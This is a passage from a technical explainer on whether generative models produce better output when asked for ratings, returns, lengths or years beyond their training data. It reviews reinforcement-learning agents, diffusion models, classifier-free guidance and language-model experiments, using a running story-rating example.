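where $f_b$ is the share of all episodes in the bin, $\bar r_b$ their average return and $r^*$ the best return in the data. They set $\lambda$ to 0.01 and $\kappa$ to the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile. The first factor stops common returns from dominating. A bin with 50% of the episodes gets a factor of 0.98 and a bin with 1% gets 0.5, so the common bin is only about twice as likely to be drawn instead of 50 times. The second factor favours high returns, and a bin that lies $3\kappa$ below the best gets a twentieth of the weight of one at the top.

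Discarding poor episodes worked less well than weighting. On the walker's replay set, RvS scored 54.0 with ordinary training, 61.2 with weighting and 47.1 when trained on only the best tenth of the episodes.

The second part trains the network on values above the observed maximum. For episodes in the top 5%, the program adds a random amount to the return labels, large enough that the label at the start of the episode is at least $r^*$. The network must still predict the action that the recorded agent took. In the story example, the developer would show the model its stories rated 8 a second time with labels such as 9, 10 and 11. The model learns to respond to any label above the observed maximum by imitating the best examples in its data, so its behavior levels off as the label rises.

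Only the second part of the repair, the random labels, restored the score of RvS on HalfCheetah. On the medium set, weighting alone lowered the score from 16.2 to 4.0, the random labels alone raised it to 40.7, and both together gave 42.2. The two HalfCheetah sets on which RvS had collapsed account for nearly two thirds of its total gain across the nine datasets. On average, the repair raised the scores of RvS by 18% and those of Decision Transformer by 8%.

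The random amounts span about 3,460 points. If half the expert return for HalfCheetah is 6,000, the full return is about 12,000. The medium agent's episodes reach well under half of that, so the expert target was probably still higher than any label in training. But the network had learned the same actions across a wide band of high labels, and a ReLU network whose output is constant at the edge of its training range keeps that output for some distance beyond it.

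When the researchers applied the random labels to all episodes instead of the top 5%, results on the walker's replay set were poor, because the agent learned to respond to high targets with the actions of bad episodes. Giving this part of the training too much weight also hurt performance. In a set of maze tasks, the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a request for success never exceeds the maximum return. There the random labels made almost no difference, with an average success rate of 18.2% against 18.3%.

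#### Clipping the request

A simpler remedy, as for the story model, is to clip every higher target to the observed maximum. Nguyen and colleagues tested RvS on the walker with targets of 0.8 and 1.0 times the maximum and of one and two times the expert return. The maximum worked best on the replay and expert sets, but 0.8 times the maximum worked best on the medium set. The best target can be somewhat below the maximum because the highest return may come from a single episode, which gives the model little to learn from, whereas many stories have the top rating of 8.

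The researchers also object that clipping prevents an agent from outperforming its training data, whereas their method allows it. As evidence, they report that the repaired RvS, given targets five times the best recorded return, got far more than that return in Qbert and Seaquest. This comparison has the same problem with units as the earlier one. On the scale where 100 is a professional player, the repaired agent scored 19.1 in Qbert and 1.4 in Seaquest, while the imitating transformer without any target scored 17.3 and 2.1. The repair did prevent a collapse, since ordinary RvS scored −0.4 and 0.2.

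Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method does not reach the ideal, in which achieved returns keep rising with the target. They call it an open question whether strong generalisation beyond the recorded data is possible.

### Diffusion models with a target reward

Image generators usually use a different kind of model, the diffusion model, which learns to reverse a process that gradually turns each training example into random noise (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024, *An Overview of Diffusion Models*). To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, typically over hundreds of steps. At each step, a network estimates which direction of change would make the noisy image more probable. In a conditional model, the network also receives the condition value at every step.

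Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, tested how a conditional diffusion model responds as the target reward rises. They trained the model on artificial examples of 64 numbers each, all lying in a 16-dimensional subspace, much as photographs occupy a small part of all possible arrangements of pixels. The true reward rose in one direction within the subspace, and outputs outside the subspace were penalized by five times their squared distance from it. Rewards in the training data average 0 with a variance of 1, and about one example in 30,000 exceeds 4.

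For small targets, the average reward of the generated examples rose almost in proportion to the target. At higher targets, the average began to fall, the outputs drifted out of the subspace and became less alike, and their rewards spread out below the target.

#### What grows with the target

The researchers prove a bound on the shortfall, the difference between the target $a$ and the average reward that the model achieves. The bound is a sum of three terms. With $d$ for the dimension of the subspace, $D$ for the number of values in each example, $n_1$ for the number of examples without a measured reward and $n_2$ for the number with one, the first two grow in proportion to

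$$\sqrt{a^2 + d}\,\sqrt{\frac{d \log n_2}{n_2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad a\,\max(a, d)\left(\frac{d^2 D + D^2 d}{n_1}\right)^{1/6}$$

The first term comes from errors made by the separate model that learns the reward from the measured examples and labels the rest. The simple form above holds when the data vary equally in all directions of the subspace, as in the simulation. The second term comes from the diffusion model's own errors inside the subspace. The third is the penalty for leaving the subspace, and the proven upper bound on the distance from it also rises with $a$.

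The second term grows faster with the target once the target exceeds $d$. With $d = 16$, raising the target from 4 to 8 doubles the term, but raising it from 16 to 32 quadruples it. More data reduces the term slowly, because the term shrinks with the sixth root of the number of examples. A developer needs 64 times as many examples to halve the term, and about 4,100 times as many to make up for the step from 16 to 32.

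If the shortfall grows with the square of the target, the achieved reward rises to a peak and then falls. For example, if the shortfall is $0.05a^2$ for a target of $a$, the achieved reward is $a - 0.05a^2$. This is 4.2 for a target of 6, peaks at 5 for a target of 10, and is back at 0 for a target of 20. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the shortfall, so it does not prove that the reward must fall, but the simulated curve has this shape.

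*Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, gives a rule for choosing a safe target. If the measured examples have an average reward of $s$, the target can exceed $s$ by a margin on the order of $d\sqrt{\log n_2}/n_2$, and the generated examples will then average at least $s$ with high probability. This requires far more unmeasured examples than measured ones and negligible drift out of the subspace. With $d = 16$ and $n_2 = 1{,}000$ measured examples, the margin is about 0.04, up to a constant factor. The guarantee therefore covers targets close to the data's average reward, but not targets near the highest.

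#### Plans for a robot

Li and colleagues also reran Decision Diffuser, an agent based on a diffusion model. It generates a whole stretch of an episode for a given target return, and a second network predicts the actions that would lead from each state to the next. They used the Hopper recordings that mix medium and expert episodes, and averaged the return over ten episodes for each target. The achieved return fell once the target exceeded 320.

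The theoretical maximum on the scale is 400, so the decline began while the target was still achievable in principle. It may have begun where good recordings become rare, not where they stop, which would fit with RvS sometimes doing best with a target of 0.8 times the maximum. At its better settings, the agent performed about as well as the leading methods of the time.

#### Designs with a top score

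The same technique can search for designs, such as molecules or products, when testing new ones is expensive. The developer trains a model on designs with measured scores to produce a design for a given score, then asks for a very high score. Unlike an agent, the model gets no feedback during generation, so it cannot subtract rewards from the target.

Li and colleagues describe two earlier methods of this kind. Model Inversion Networks, which Aviral Kumar and Sergey Levine proposed in 2020, learn a mapping from scores to designs and then generate designs for the best possible score. The repair for RvS adapts Kumar and Levine's weighting formula. In 2023, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues used a diffusion model for the same purpose.

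The 2023 simulation tests this approach, and the 2024 version presents it as a product design problem. The falling curve therefore applies to design too, so a developer who asks for the highest imaginable score can get worse designs than one who asks for a moderately high score. The developer also can't find the best score to ask for without testing some of the designs, because the model that estimates the reward makes its largest errors on unusual ones.

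Li and colleagues prove a similar bound for scores that a model infers from people's choices between pairs of designs. Adding 10 to every inferred score would explain the same choices equally well, so the developer has to set the zero point by convention. A score of 8 or a request for 10 therefore has meaning only relative to the collection that produced the scale.

### Guidance

Guidance leaves the condition value at a familiar setting and exaggerates its effect. It rests on Bayes' rule once more. Taking logarithms and then gradients, which give the direction of steepest increase in probability, turns the rule into a sum:

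$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x)$$

The first term on the right makes an image more plausible in general, and the second makes it more typical of the condition value $c$. To strengthen the condition, the developer multiplies the second term by a number greater than 1.

In one version of the method, a separate network supplies the second term. Yuan and colleagues added such a network to Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, without retraining the generator itself. The network predicts a reward $\mu(x)$ from a noisy image, and the second term for a target $y$ becomes

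$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,(y - \mu(x))\,\nabla_x \mu(x)$$

where the researchers choose $1/\sigma^2$ as the strength. With a strength of 100 and an image whose predicted reward is 1, a target of 2 multiplies the gradient by 100 and a target of 16 multiplies it by 1,500. A higher target here is the same thing as a stronger push.

The researchers used an image classifier with a random final layer as their true reward, and it happened to favour colourful natural scenes. They generated 100 images for each combination of five strengths and five targets. The predicted reward rose with the target, but the gap between predicted and true reward widened, and the images became more vivid while their quality fell.

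#### Guidance without a second network

The more common version, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans published in 2022, is classifier-free guidance. During training, the developer hides the condition value for some of the examples, so that one network learns to generate both with and without it. At each step of generation, the program computes both estimates, $s(x, c)$ with the condition value and $s(x)$ without it, and combines them:

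$$\tilde s(x, c) = s(x) + w\,\bigl(s(x, c) - s(x)\bigr)$$

A weight $w$ of 1 gives the ordinary conditional model. A higher weight extrapolates along the line from the unconditional estimate through the conditional one, to a point beyond both. The technique was standard in leading image generators by 2023.

An example with one measurable property shows what this does. Suppose the colourfulness of all images in a collection follows a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and that of the top-rated images has mean 8 and standard deviation 1. Guidance toward "top-rated" then aims at these distributions:

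| Weight $w$ | Average colourfulness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 8.75 | 0.50 |

The images become somewhat more colourful than the top-rated ones and much more alike. However high the weight, the average never exceeds 9, the level at which an image is most likely to be top-rated. If both groups had a standard deviation of 1, there would be no such limit. The average would rise by 3 for every unit of weight, to 11 at a weight of 2 and 20 at a weight of 5. How far guidance goes beyond the data therefore depends on how the examples without the label are spread. (A real diffusion model applies the formula at every noise level, which reproduces these distributions only approximately.)

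The same formula works on the logits of a language model. In the earlier example, 10% of all stories and 60% of the stories rated 8 ended in a twist. If the model were asked for an 8, 95% of its stories would end in a twist with a weight of 2, and 99.6% with a weight of 3.

The network receives only the value for 8, which it saw in training, so it doesn't need to represent the order of the ratings. With tags, guidance can therefore go further than q8 without using the untrained row for q10.

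Evidence about better stories is still lacking, however. The formula rests on the assumption that more of whatever separates an 8 from an average story would make a 10. This is reasonable for a quality like clear plotting but doubtful for twists, which readers may like because most stories lack them.

Guidance also amplifies accidental correlations. Suppose 2% of all stories feature a dragon, but 6% of the stories scored 8 do because one popular author wrote many of them. At a weight of 1, 6% of the stories generated for a request for an 8 feature a dragon, which is harmless. The share rises to 17% at a weight of 2 and 38% at a weight of 3. The developer has to find a suitable weight by scoring stories generated at several weights, just as the original RvS researchers had to find a suitable target by trying several.

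## Language models asked for lengths, dates and scores beyond their training examples

Requests for a length, a year or a measured score show more directly than requests for a quality rating how a language model responds to numbers beyond its training examples. A program can count a story's words, but only readers can judge whether the story deserves a 10.

### Answers longer than the training answers

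A word count requested in a prompt is a condition value, and the length of the answer shows whether the model met it. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight chat models with requests for 1,000 to 30,000 words on subjects such as the history of the Roman Empire. Every model's output levelled off at around 2,000 words. For requests above 10,000 words, the average length fell because the models refused more often. Technical limits on output length did not cut off any answers, so they did not cause the shortfall.

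The models had processed much longer texts in pretraining, so Bai and colleagues looked for the cause in fine-tuning. They started with GLM-4-9B, a pretrained model with 9 billion parameters, and 180,000 example answers. They fine-tuned three versions of the model, each on only the answers up to a different maximum length, and then asked each version for up to 4,000 words.

| Longest answer in the fine-tuning data | Share of the data kept | Maximum output length |
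|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

Each version's output length levels off near that of its longest training answer. The third version was trained on only about 3,400 more examples than the second, yet its maximum output was twice as long. The first version exceeded its longest example by a fifth, so the limit is approximate.

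The way a model stops may explain both the plateau and the small excess. At every step, the model gives some probability to a marker that ends the answer. Suppose a model fine-tuned on answers of up to 500 words has a 1% chance of stopping at each word after that. It then writes about 100 extra words on average, and its chance of reaching 4,000 words is practically zero. To reach 4,000 words even a third of the time, it would need a stopping probability of about 1 in 3,500 per word, and it has no fine-tuning examples longer than 500 words from which to learn this.

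The filter also removed long answers but not necessarily the requests for them. If a user had asked for 3,000 words and the example answer had 450, the pair stayed in the data and taught the model to respond to a large number with a short text. Bai and colleagues point out that developers build many fine-tuning sets from existing models' answers, so the sets inherit those models' length limits. The plateau may therefore come partly from training examples that paired large requested lengths with short answers, rather than from the requested length being unfamiliar.

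#### Six thousand long examples

The researchers then raised the limit on output length. To get long training examples, they had GPT-4o write a plan with a word count for each paragraph, between 200 and 1,000 words, and then write the paragraphs one by one. This method alone extended GPT-4o's answers from about 2,000 words to about 20,000, because each request stayed within the range of lengths it could already write. A developer can build a long article this way because lengths add up, but the method doesn't carry over to ratings, since combining two stories rated 5 doesn't produce a story rated 10.

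They added 6,000 answers made this way to the 180,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned GLM-4-9B again. Most of the added answers were between 2,000 and 10,000 words long. The table gives a length score, which is 100 if the answer has the requested length and 0 if it has a third of that length or less.

| Model | Requests for 2,000–4,000 words | Requests for 4,000–20,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 65.5 | 5.6 |
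| GLM-4-9B, ordinary examples only | 25.7 | 0 |
| GLM-4-9B, with 6,000 planned long answers | 76.0 | 80.3 |
| GLM-4-9B, with 6,000 long web texts | 18.1 | 0 |

The model trained on the planned answers could write answers of 10,000 to 20,000 words. Its score on requests below 500 words did not change, so it had not simply learned to write more in every case. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated its longest answers higher in quality than those of the model trained without the planned answers (77.3 against 71.9). The new maximum length is again near the upper end of the training data, which included fewer than 100 answers of 20,000 words or more.

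The last row shows that widening the training range does not always help. Bai and colleagues took texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words from pretraining data and had a model write an instruction that could have led to each one. Adding these texts did not help, which the researchers attribute to messy web text and instructions unlike those of real users. Adding stories scored 9 or 10 from another collection may similarly have little effect on the story model unless they resemble the original stories and come with requests in the form that users will write.

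*WritingBench*, a test of writing ability from March 2025, found that most models still typically stopped at about 3,000 tokens, roughly 2,250 English words. The exceptions were Qwen-Max and LongWriter, which Bai and colleagues trained. Smaller models tended to repeat themselves. Developers have released several generations of models since then, and the limit has probably changed along with the length of their training examples.

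### Years after the last training year

Users always end up asking a language model about years beyond its training range, because they keep using it after training ends. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 737 million parameters on news articles from 2010 to 2018, with a prefix such as "year: 2014" in front of each text. The model had to fill in missing names and dates. The right answer can depend on the year. For "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", it is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019.

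They compared this model with one that received no year and with a set of nine models, one for each year of news. They tested all of them on filling gaps in texts and facts from 2019 and 2020. The set of nine had no model for those years, so they used its 2018 model, which is the same remedy as replacing a request for 10 with an 8. The scores measure the overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, up to 100.

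| Training | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No year given | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model with a year prefix | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The model with the prefix had the best scores for 2019 and 2020, even though both years were outside its training range. It beat the clipped request by 2.8 points on news and 0.4 on changing facts. This doesn't prove that an unseen year is a better input than 2018, because each of the nine models specialised in a single year of news. A cleaner comparison would give the model with the prefix the same questions twice, once with the true year and once with "year: 2018".

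The prefix was also more familiar to the model than a tag like q10. The researchers started from a model pretrained on web text collected in April 2019, so it had processed "2019" in many sentences, though never as a prefix for a news text.

Training data can't show which players will change clubs after training ends, so the best a model can do is repeat the latest answer, with less confidence for facts that change often. Dhingra and colleagues tested this by asking models about increasingly distant future years, using facts that change frequently, rarely or never. The models' predictions became uncertain fastest for the facts that change frequently, although the researchers call this evidence qualitative. Hein and colleagues found the opposite in ReLU classifiers, which became nearly certain when given numbers beyond their training range.

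A later design, *TiMoE* (2025), has several expert networks trained on different periods. It takes a date as a separate input and switches off every expert trained on later text. On questions that depend on time, the best versions scored about 3% higher than other models of similar size, which received the date in the prompt. If the date only selects experts, any date after the last training period leaves all of them on, so the model plateaus by design, treating 2030 exactly like 2050.

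#### A year that the model states but does not use

Giving a language model a new number can change its answers about that number without changing how it writes. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured a model's current year both by asking it which year it was and by having it continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". The continuation "was" puts the year in the past, while "is" or "will" puts it in the present or future. The current year implied by the model's grammar is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more likely than the past forms.

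In 13 pretrained models, the year from which the model treated dates as the future was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average, so the models handle later years sensibly. They did not need examples from 2040 to do this, because pretraining text includes many sentences about years that were still in the future at the time of writing.

The researchers then used the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, to tell models that it was a different year, testing 351 target years. When asked directly, the models gave the target year in 94.6% of cases, but the year at which their verb tenses changed matched the target in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on texts with shifted years moved the tense change to the target year in one of eight models. Editing the weights could change either the stated year or the tenses, but changing one did not change the other.

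The story model might likewise state correctly that the user wants a story rated 10 and still write the same stories as for an 8.

### Scores shown in the prompt

When a prompt includes scored examples, the developer can choose exactly how far the requested score goes beyond the best one. Liu, Astorga and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization*. Bayesian optimisation searches for good settings when each test is slow or expensive, using the results so far to choose the next test. The researchers' system, LLAMBO, uses a language model for this. They tested it on hyperparameters, which are settings a developer chooses before training a machine learning model, such as how deep a decision tree may grow.

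To get new candidates, the researchers listed the settings tested so far in the prompt, each after its score. They ended with a target score and left the settings blank for GPT-3.5 to fill in. The formula for the target assumes that lower scores are better, as with an error rate. With $s_{\min}$ for the best score so far and $s_{\max}$ for the worst, the target is

$$s' = s_{\min} - \alpha\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min})$$

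The number $\alpha$ sets how far the target score is from the best observed score, as a fraction of the spread of the observed scores. The target equals the best score when $\alpha$ is zero, falls inside the observed range when $\alpha$ is negative, and is better than any observed score when $\alpha$ is positive.

For ratings, where higher is better, the fraction is added to the best score instead. If a prompt contains five stories with ratings between 3 and 8, the spread is 5 points:

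| $\alpha$ | Rating requested |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.5 |
| −0.2 | 7 |
| 0 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 8.05 |
| 0.4 | 10 |

Liu and colleagues measured each candidate's regret, which is how far its score falls short of the best possible score. As $\alpha$ rose from −0.5 to 0, both the average candidate and the best one improved. Above 0 the average got worse, which they attribute to sampling from beyond the observed results. However, the best candidate came at $\alpha = 0.01$, and they take this as a hint that the method can extrapolate.

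This is weak evidence. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.01 asks for a score that beats the best example by only 1% of the spread, which for the stories means 8.05 instead of 8. The best of several candidates also depends more on luck than the average does. The test covered only five tuning tasks, all for random forests. When the researchers compared their method with others, they used negative values of $\alpha$, −0.2 and, for the full search, −0.1.

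The candidates also became more alike as $\alpha$ rose. On a map of the tested settings, candidates for $\alpha = -0.2$ fell in the same region as the good results so far, while those for $\alpha = 0.01$ fell outside it. So GPT-3.5 responded to the target by proposing settings different from those that had worked.

When a score is bounded, the target can be impossible to reach. If the score is accuracy, the share of correct predictions, and the tests so far range from 0.60 to 0.98, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 gives a target of 1.018, but accuracy cannot exceed 1. Impossible targets may cause part of the decline at $\alpha$ above zero, and a sweep that averages over tasks does not separate them from targets that are possible but higher than any score so far.

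#### Scrambled scores

The sweep does not show how much a language model benefits from the scores themselves. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this with another system, BioDiscoveryAgent, in which a language model chooses genes to switch off in a cell. In each of five rounds, the model picks 128 genes from more than 18,000 and then receives their measured effects. The aim is to find as many hits, or genes with a strong effect, as possible. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers shuffled the results among the genes, so that the model received real measurements attached to the wrong genes.

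The table gives the average number of hits across five datasets, calculated here from the results for each. Choosing genes at random would find about 31 hits.

| Language model | Hits with true results | Hits with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

All three did slightly better with the wrong results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly knew something about genes, but it must have learned this in pretraining. The true results did contain useful information. In one dataset, a simple statistical method using the same results and Qwen's embeddings of the genes found 93 hits, while Qwen itself found 33.

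This experiment's prompt, unlike LLAMBO's, gives no target score. GPT-3.5's proposals in LLAMBO did change with the target, so it can't have ignored the numbers altogether. But if a model makes little use of the scores beside its examples, it has no basis for working out what a score above all of them would require.

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026), a theory of how models learn from examples in a prompt, starts from the opposite assumption, that a model writes better answers after high-scoring examples than after low-scoring ones. Both can be true, because high-scoring examples are usually better and a model can imitate them without using the numbers beside them. To find out whether the story model uses the ratings, its developer can shuffle them among the stories in the prompt. If the new stories are as good as before, the model was not using the ratings, and asking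 for a 10 would be no different from asking for another story like those in the prompt.

#### Repeating the search with newer models

Later tests of LLAMBO compare whole systems and make it less clear how well the method works. Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization*, replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama 3.1 70B. They confirmed that the language model proposes better candidates than the usual sampling methods, but found it worse than standard statistical models at predicting the score of given settings. With two smaller language models, the system often returned invalid output and predicted scores unrelated to the real ones. They did not repeat the sweep over $\alpha$.

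Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HAPBO*, reran LLAMBO with Qwen3.5-122B on 40 tuning tasks. LLAMBO's final regret was 0.0074, compared with 0.0092 for ordinary Bayesian optimisation without a language model, 0.0145 for random search and 0.0026 for their own method. Their method queries the language model only once, before the search, for a description of where good settings are likely to lie. An ordinary algorithm then handles all the scores. LLAMBO used about 79,700 tokens for each test it proposed, and the new method used none after the initial query.

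Giroux and colleagues also gave the systems descriptions of artificial problems, some more accurate than others. LLAMBO did acceptably only when the description closely matched the true problem. Together with the shuffled gene results, this suggests that a language model helps mostly through what it had already learned about the subject, and less through its handling of the scores. None of these comparisons varied how far the target lies beyond the best score, so the evidence on that point is still the 2024 sweep with GPT-3.5.

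### Scales learned from labels and scales learned from ordinary text

Language models fine-tuned with scores in the prompt are the closest match to the story model. SteerLM, which Wang and colleagues used in *HelpSteer*, starts with answers that people have scored for several attributes. It trains one model to predict these scores and uses that model to score a larger collection of answers. It then fine-tunes a language model to produce each answer from the question and a line of text listing every attribute and its score. In a further round, the language model generates answers for high scores and the first model scores them, so an answer requested as a 4 but scored as a 3 becomes a training example of a 3.

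Wang and colleagues never requested more than a 4, the top of their scale, and no published test seems to have asked such a model for a 5. A 5 would be an unusually favourable case because it is a single digit, which avoids the trouble with digit splitting, and because web text contains many five-star reviews in which a 4 is good and a 5 is perfect. A developer could run the test in an afternoon and compare the answers with those for a request of 4.

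If a model fine-tuned on answers scored 0 to 4 gave better answers when asked for a 5, there would be two possible explanations. It might have learned from the labelled answers how quality changes with the score and continued the trend, or it might be drawing on what "5" means in reviews, which fine-tuning did not teach. Only the learned trend would carry over to a scale that nobody has used before.

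A model trained on ordinary text learns about ratings from how people write them. A review usually discusses a book without including its text, so "10/10" mostly appears near praise and seldom near an excellent story, except on sites that publish stories with their readers' ratings. When asked for a 10/10 story, a model that relies on this association might write a more enthusiastic story rather than a better one, using the adjectives of a happy reviewer.

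When reviewers give a score past the end of a scale, such as 11/10 or 12/10, they are usually expressing delight, and sometimes sarcasm. A language model trained on many such reviews has good reason to treat "12/10" as a sign of a joking tone. That would be a correct reading of the phrase, but a poor response to a developer who used it to ask for text two points better than a 10.

Without the "out of 10", a score of 12 is ambiguous. It is a respectable pass in French schools, which mark out of 20, but a very low mark on a percentage scale. The highest score in the story collection is 8. Labels such as "8/10" would at least make the maximum clear, and a request for "10/10" would then be new to the collection but otherwise ordinary.

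When pretraining and fine-tuning conflict, pretraining doesn't always determine the model's behavior. GLM-4-9B had processed long texts in pretraining but gave short answers like those in its fine-tuning data. In contrast, fine-tuning on shifted years mostly failed to change the choice of tense. A model learns how long an answer should be mainly from example answers, while almost all of its pretraining text links years to verb forms. Ratings are in between, since a model learns how reviews describe an 8 during pretraining and what these readers liked during fine-tuning.

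The developer can find out which source matters more by training a second story model with the scale reversed, so that each label is 9 minus the rating, the best stories are labeled 1 and the worst are labeled 8. In the original model, a 10 means an excellent story according to both sources, so a good story doesn't show which one the model is using. If the reversed model writes its worst stories when asked for a 10, it is following the labels, whereas good stories would mean it is relying on the usual meaning of 10. A request for something better than the best training stories is now a 0, which in ordinary reviews means very bad work.

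## Does asking for more than the maximum produce better work?

When a developer asks the story model for a 10, readers will like the result better than the model's 8s only if four things hold:

1. The model learned the rating as a quantity and not as eight separate cases.
2. Its output keeps changing with that quantity past the observed maximum.
3. What keeps changing is the quality of the stories, not a feature that merely went with high ratings.
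4. The model has the ability to write a better story.

A developer who gives each of these an 80% chance, provided that the ones above it hold, should give all four together only 41%.

### The rating as a quantity

There is good reason to expect a network to treat a scalar rating as a quantity, because all eight ratings pass through the same weights and the network needs extra bends in its function to treat each one as a separate case. For ratings written as digits in text, pretraining supports the same expectation, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models place numbers on a helix that moves steadily in one direction. Agents given a target return also reached returns that rose with the target, within the range of their recordings.

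But better stories at each step from 1 to 8 don't show that the model learned the rating as a quantity, because a model that had memorised eight separate cases would produce the same pattern. A developer could test for this by removing every story rated 5, training the model and then requesting a 5. A model that learned a quantity should write stories somewhere between its 4s and its 6s, while a model that memorised separate cases would have learned nothing about 5s. Opaque tags can't pass this test, because training never changes the row for q5. For the other encodings, passing would make a sensible response to a 9 more plausible but wouldn't guarantee it.

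### Past the last example

Xu and colleagues' theorem that a ReLU network's output follows a straight line far from its training data is the best support for the claim that the rating's effect continues past the maximum. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' suggestion that agents could apply what they learn from low returns to high ones also supports this claim, though their guarantee does not cover target returns unseen in training.

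Nguyen and colleagues found that agents' returns followed the target up to about the best recording, then either held steady or dropped. Steady returns count against the claim that the target keeps having an effect beyond the training range, because the agents may have stopped responding to it. A drop can occur while the agent is still responding. This happened with the feedforward agent that did worse than random movement on HalfCheetah, whose actions had probably moved outside what the recordings covered. Its target still affected its behaviour but no longer improved the return.

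Theorems about extrapolation can't determine whether asking for a rating above the training maximum produces better stories. Suppose the logit for some feature of a story rises by 0.5 for each rating point and keeps rising beyond 8. If the feature is a clear plot, readers may be delighted with a story requested at 10, but if it is ornate language, they may give up after a page. The weights and the straight line are the same in both cases, so the same theorems apply to both. The theorems relate a network's inputs to its outputs, so they apply to claims about how a quantity continues outside the training range, but they do not cover what readers think of the text or whether the model can write it.

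Guidance doesn't need an ordered scale or an unseen label, but it still depends on the stories rated 8 differing in quality from the others and on the model being able to write something better.

### Quality, or something that came with it

Readers gave the ratings, so the features they like should vary with the rating more reliably than other features do. One author's habits or one popular subject should matter less as the collection grows.

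Some features vary with the rating throughout the collection, though. Suppose stories rated 1 average 1,000 words and each further point adds 500, so the 8s average 4,500. Suppose also that readers' enjoyment rises steadily with length up to 5,000 words and then falls at the same rate. A model that continues the trend writes 5,000 words when asked for a 9, which is ideal, and 5,500 for a 10, which readers like as much as the 4,500 of an 8. It writes 50,500 words for a 100.

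In each case the model has followed the label by producing more of what separated high ratings from low ones. A network trained on the same collection to predict ratings might well score the longest story highest, because it learned the same trend, so stories can get worse and still pass this kind of automatic check. Careless or erratic ratings cause a similar failure even when no such feature separates high ratings from low ones, since a very high rating may then reflect luck.

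The developer can label length separately, much as Wang and colleagues scored verbosity apart from helpfulness. The model can then learn how higher-rated stories differ from lower-rated ones of the same length, and the developer can request a 10 at 4,500 words. This works for features that someone thought to label. It doesn't help with a feature like suspense, which is part of quality but which readers enjoy in moderation. If stories rated 8 already have the right amount of suspense, a model that continues the trend will add too much when asked for a 10.

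### The ability to write it

Whether the model can write a better story depends on everything else it has learned, including during pretraining. Raising the request from 8 to 10 may not add any skill.

A model can outperform each of the people it imitates. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three ways this happens. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, which no model could have learned in pretraining, and had simulated experts write about these facts.

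In one test, each expert knew only a fifth of the facts and made independent errors on the rest. If 100 such experts name the same person's birthplace, about 20 give the right town and the others name many different wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the most common. A model trained on writing by 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, where its answers follow the same mix as the experts' answers, its accuracy stayed close to theirs.

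Another test gave each expert particular areas of knowledge. With enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Stories could show the same effect. Suppose one author writes ghost stories that readers rate 8 and romances that they rate 4, and another author does the reverse, so each averages 6. If the first author writes 90% of the ghost stories and the second writes 90% of the romances, a model that imitates the mixture averages 7.6 on both. If each author writes both kinds equally often, the model averages only 6. It doesn't average more than 8 on either kind in either case, so this kind of gain can't produce a 10.

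In Abreu and colleagues' hardest test, the model had to combine two facts from different experts' areas, so no single expert knew the answer. It had to answer directly, without writing down the linking fact. After training on 80,000 examples that joined two facts from a single expert's area, it got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Rephrasing the single facts in more ways raised this to 37%. When the model could name the link first, it got over 60%. So models can combine knowledge from different experts, but at this size (1 billion parameters) they did it poorly unless they could work in steps.

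Stories are harder to judge than facts. Some faults are clear errors, such as a character who dies in one chapter and speaks in the next, and a model could make fewer of these than any single author. But at temperature 0 a model also picks the most common plot developments, so the story with the fewest mistakes may be dull. The researchers acknowledge that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills, which a model might need to write a story better than all its training stories.

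The gains in these tests came from varied sources, a low temperature or an extra reasoning step, not from asking for more than the maximum, so a developer could look for the same gains while requesting an 8.

### Predicting the best author, or one who does not exist

Researchers disagree about whether a model trained to predict human text can go beyond the best of it.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat a language model as a predictor of the text that its developers' data collection would pick up. The prompt serves as evidence, and the model continues it with whatever the most probable source would have written. They gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Its continuation opened by denying that any single solution exists, as a real article with that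 title probably would. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, naming a research group that works on the problem, the continuation was presented as a full solution. They point out that nobody can tell from this whether it was the model's best attempt.

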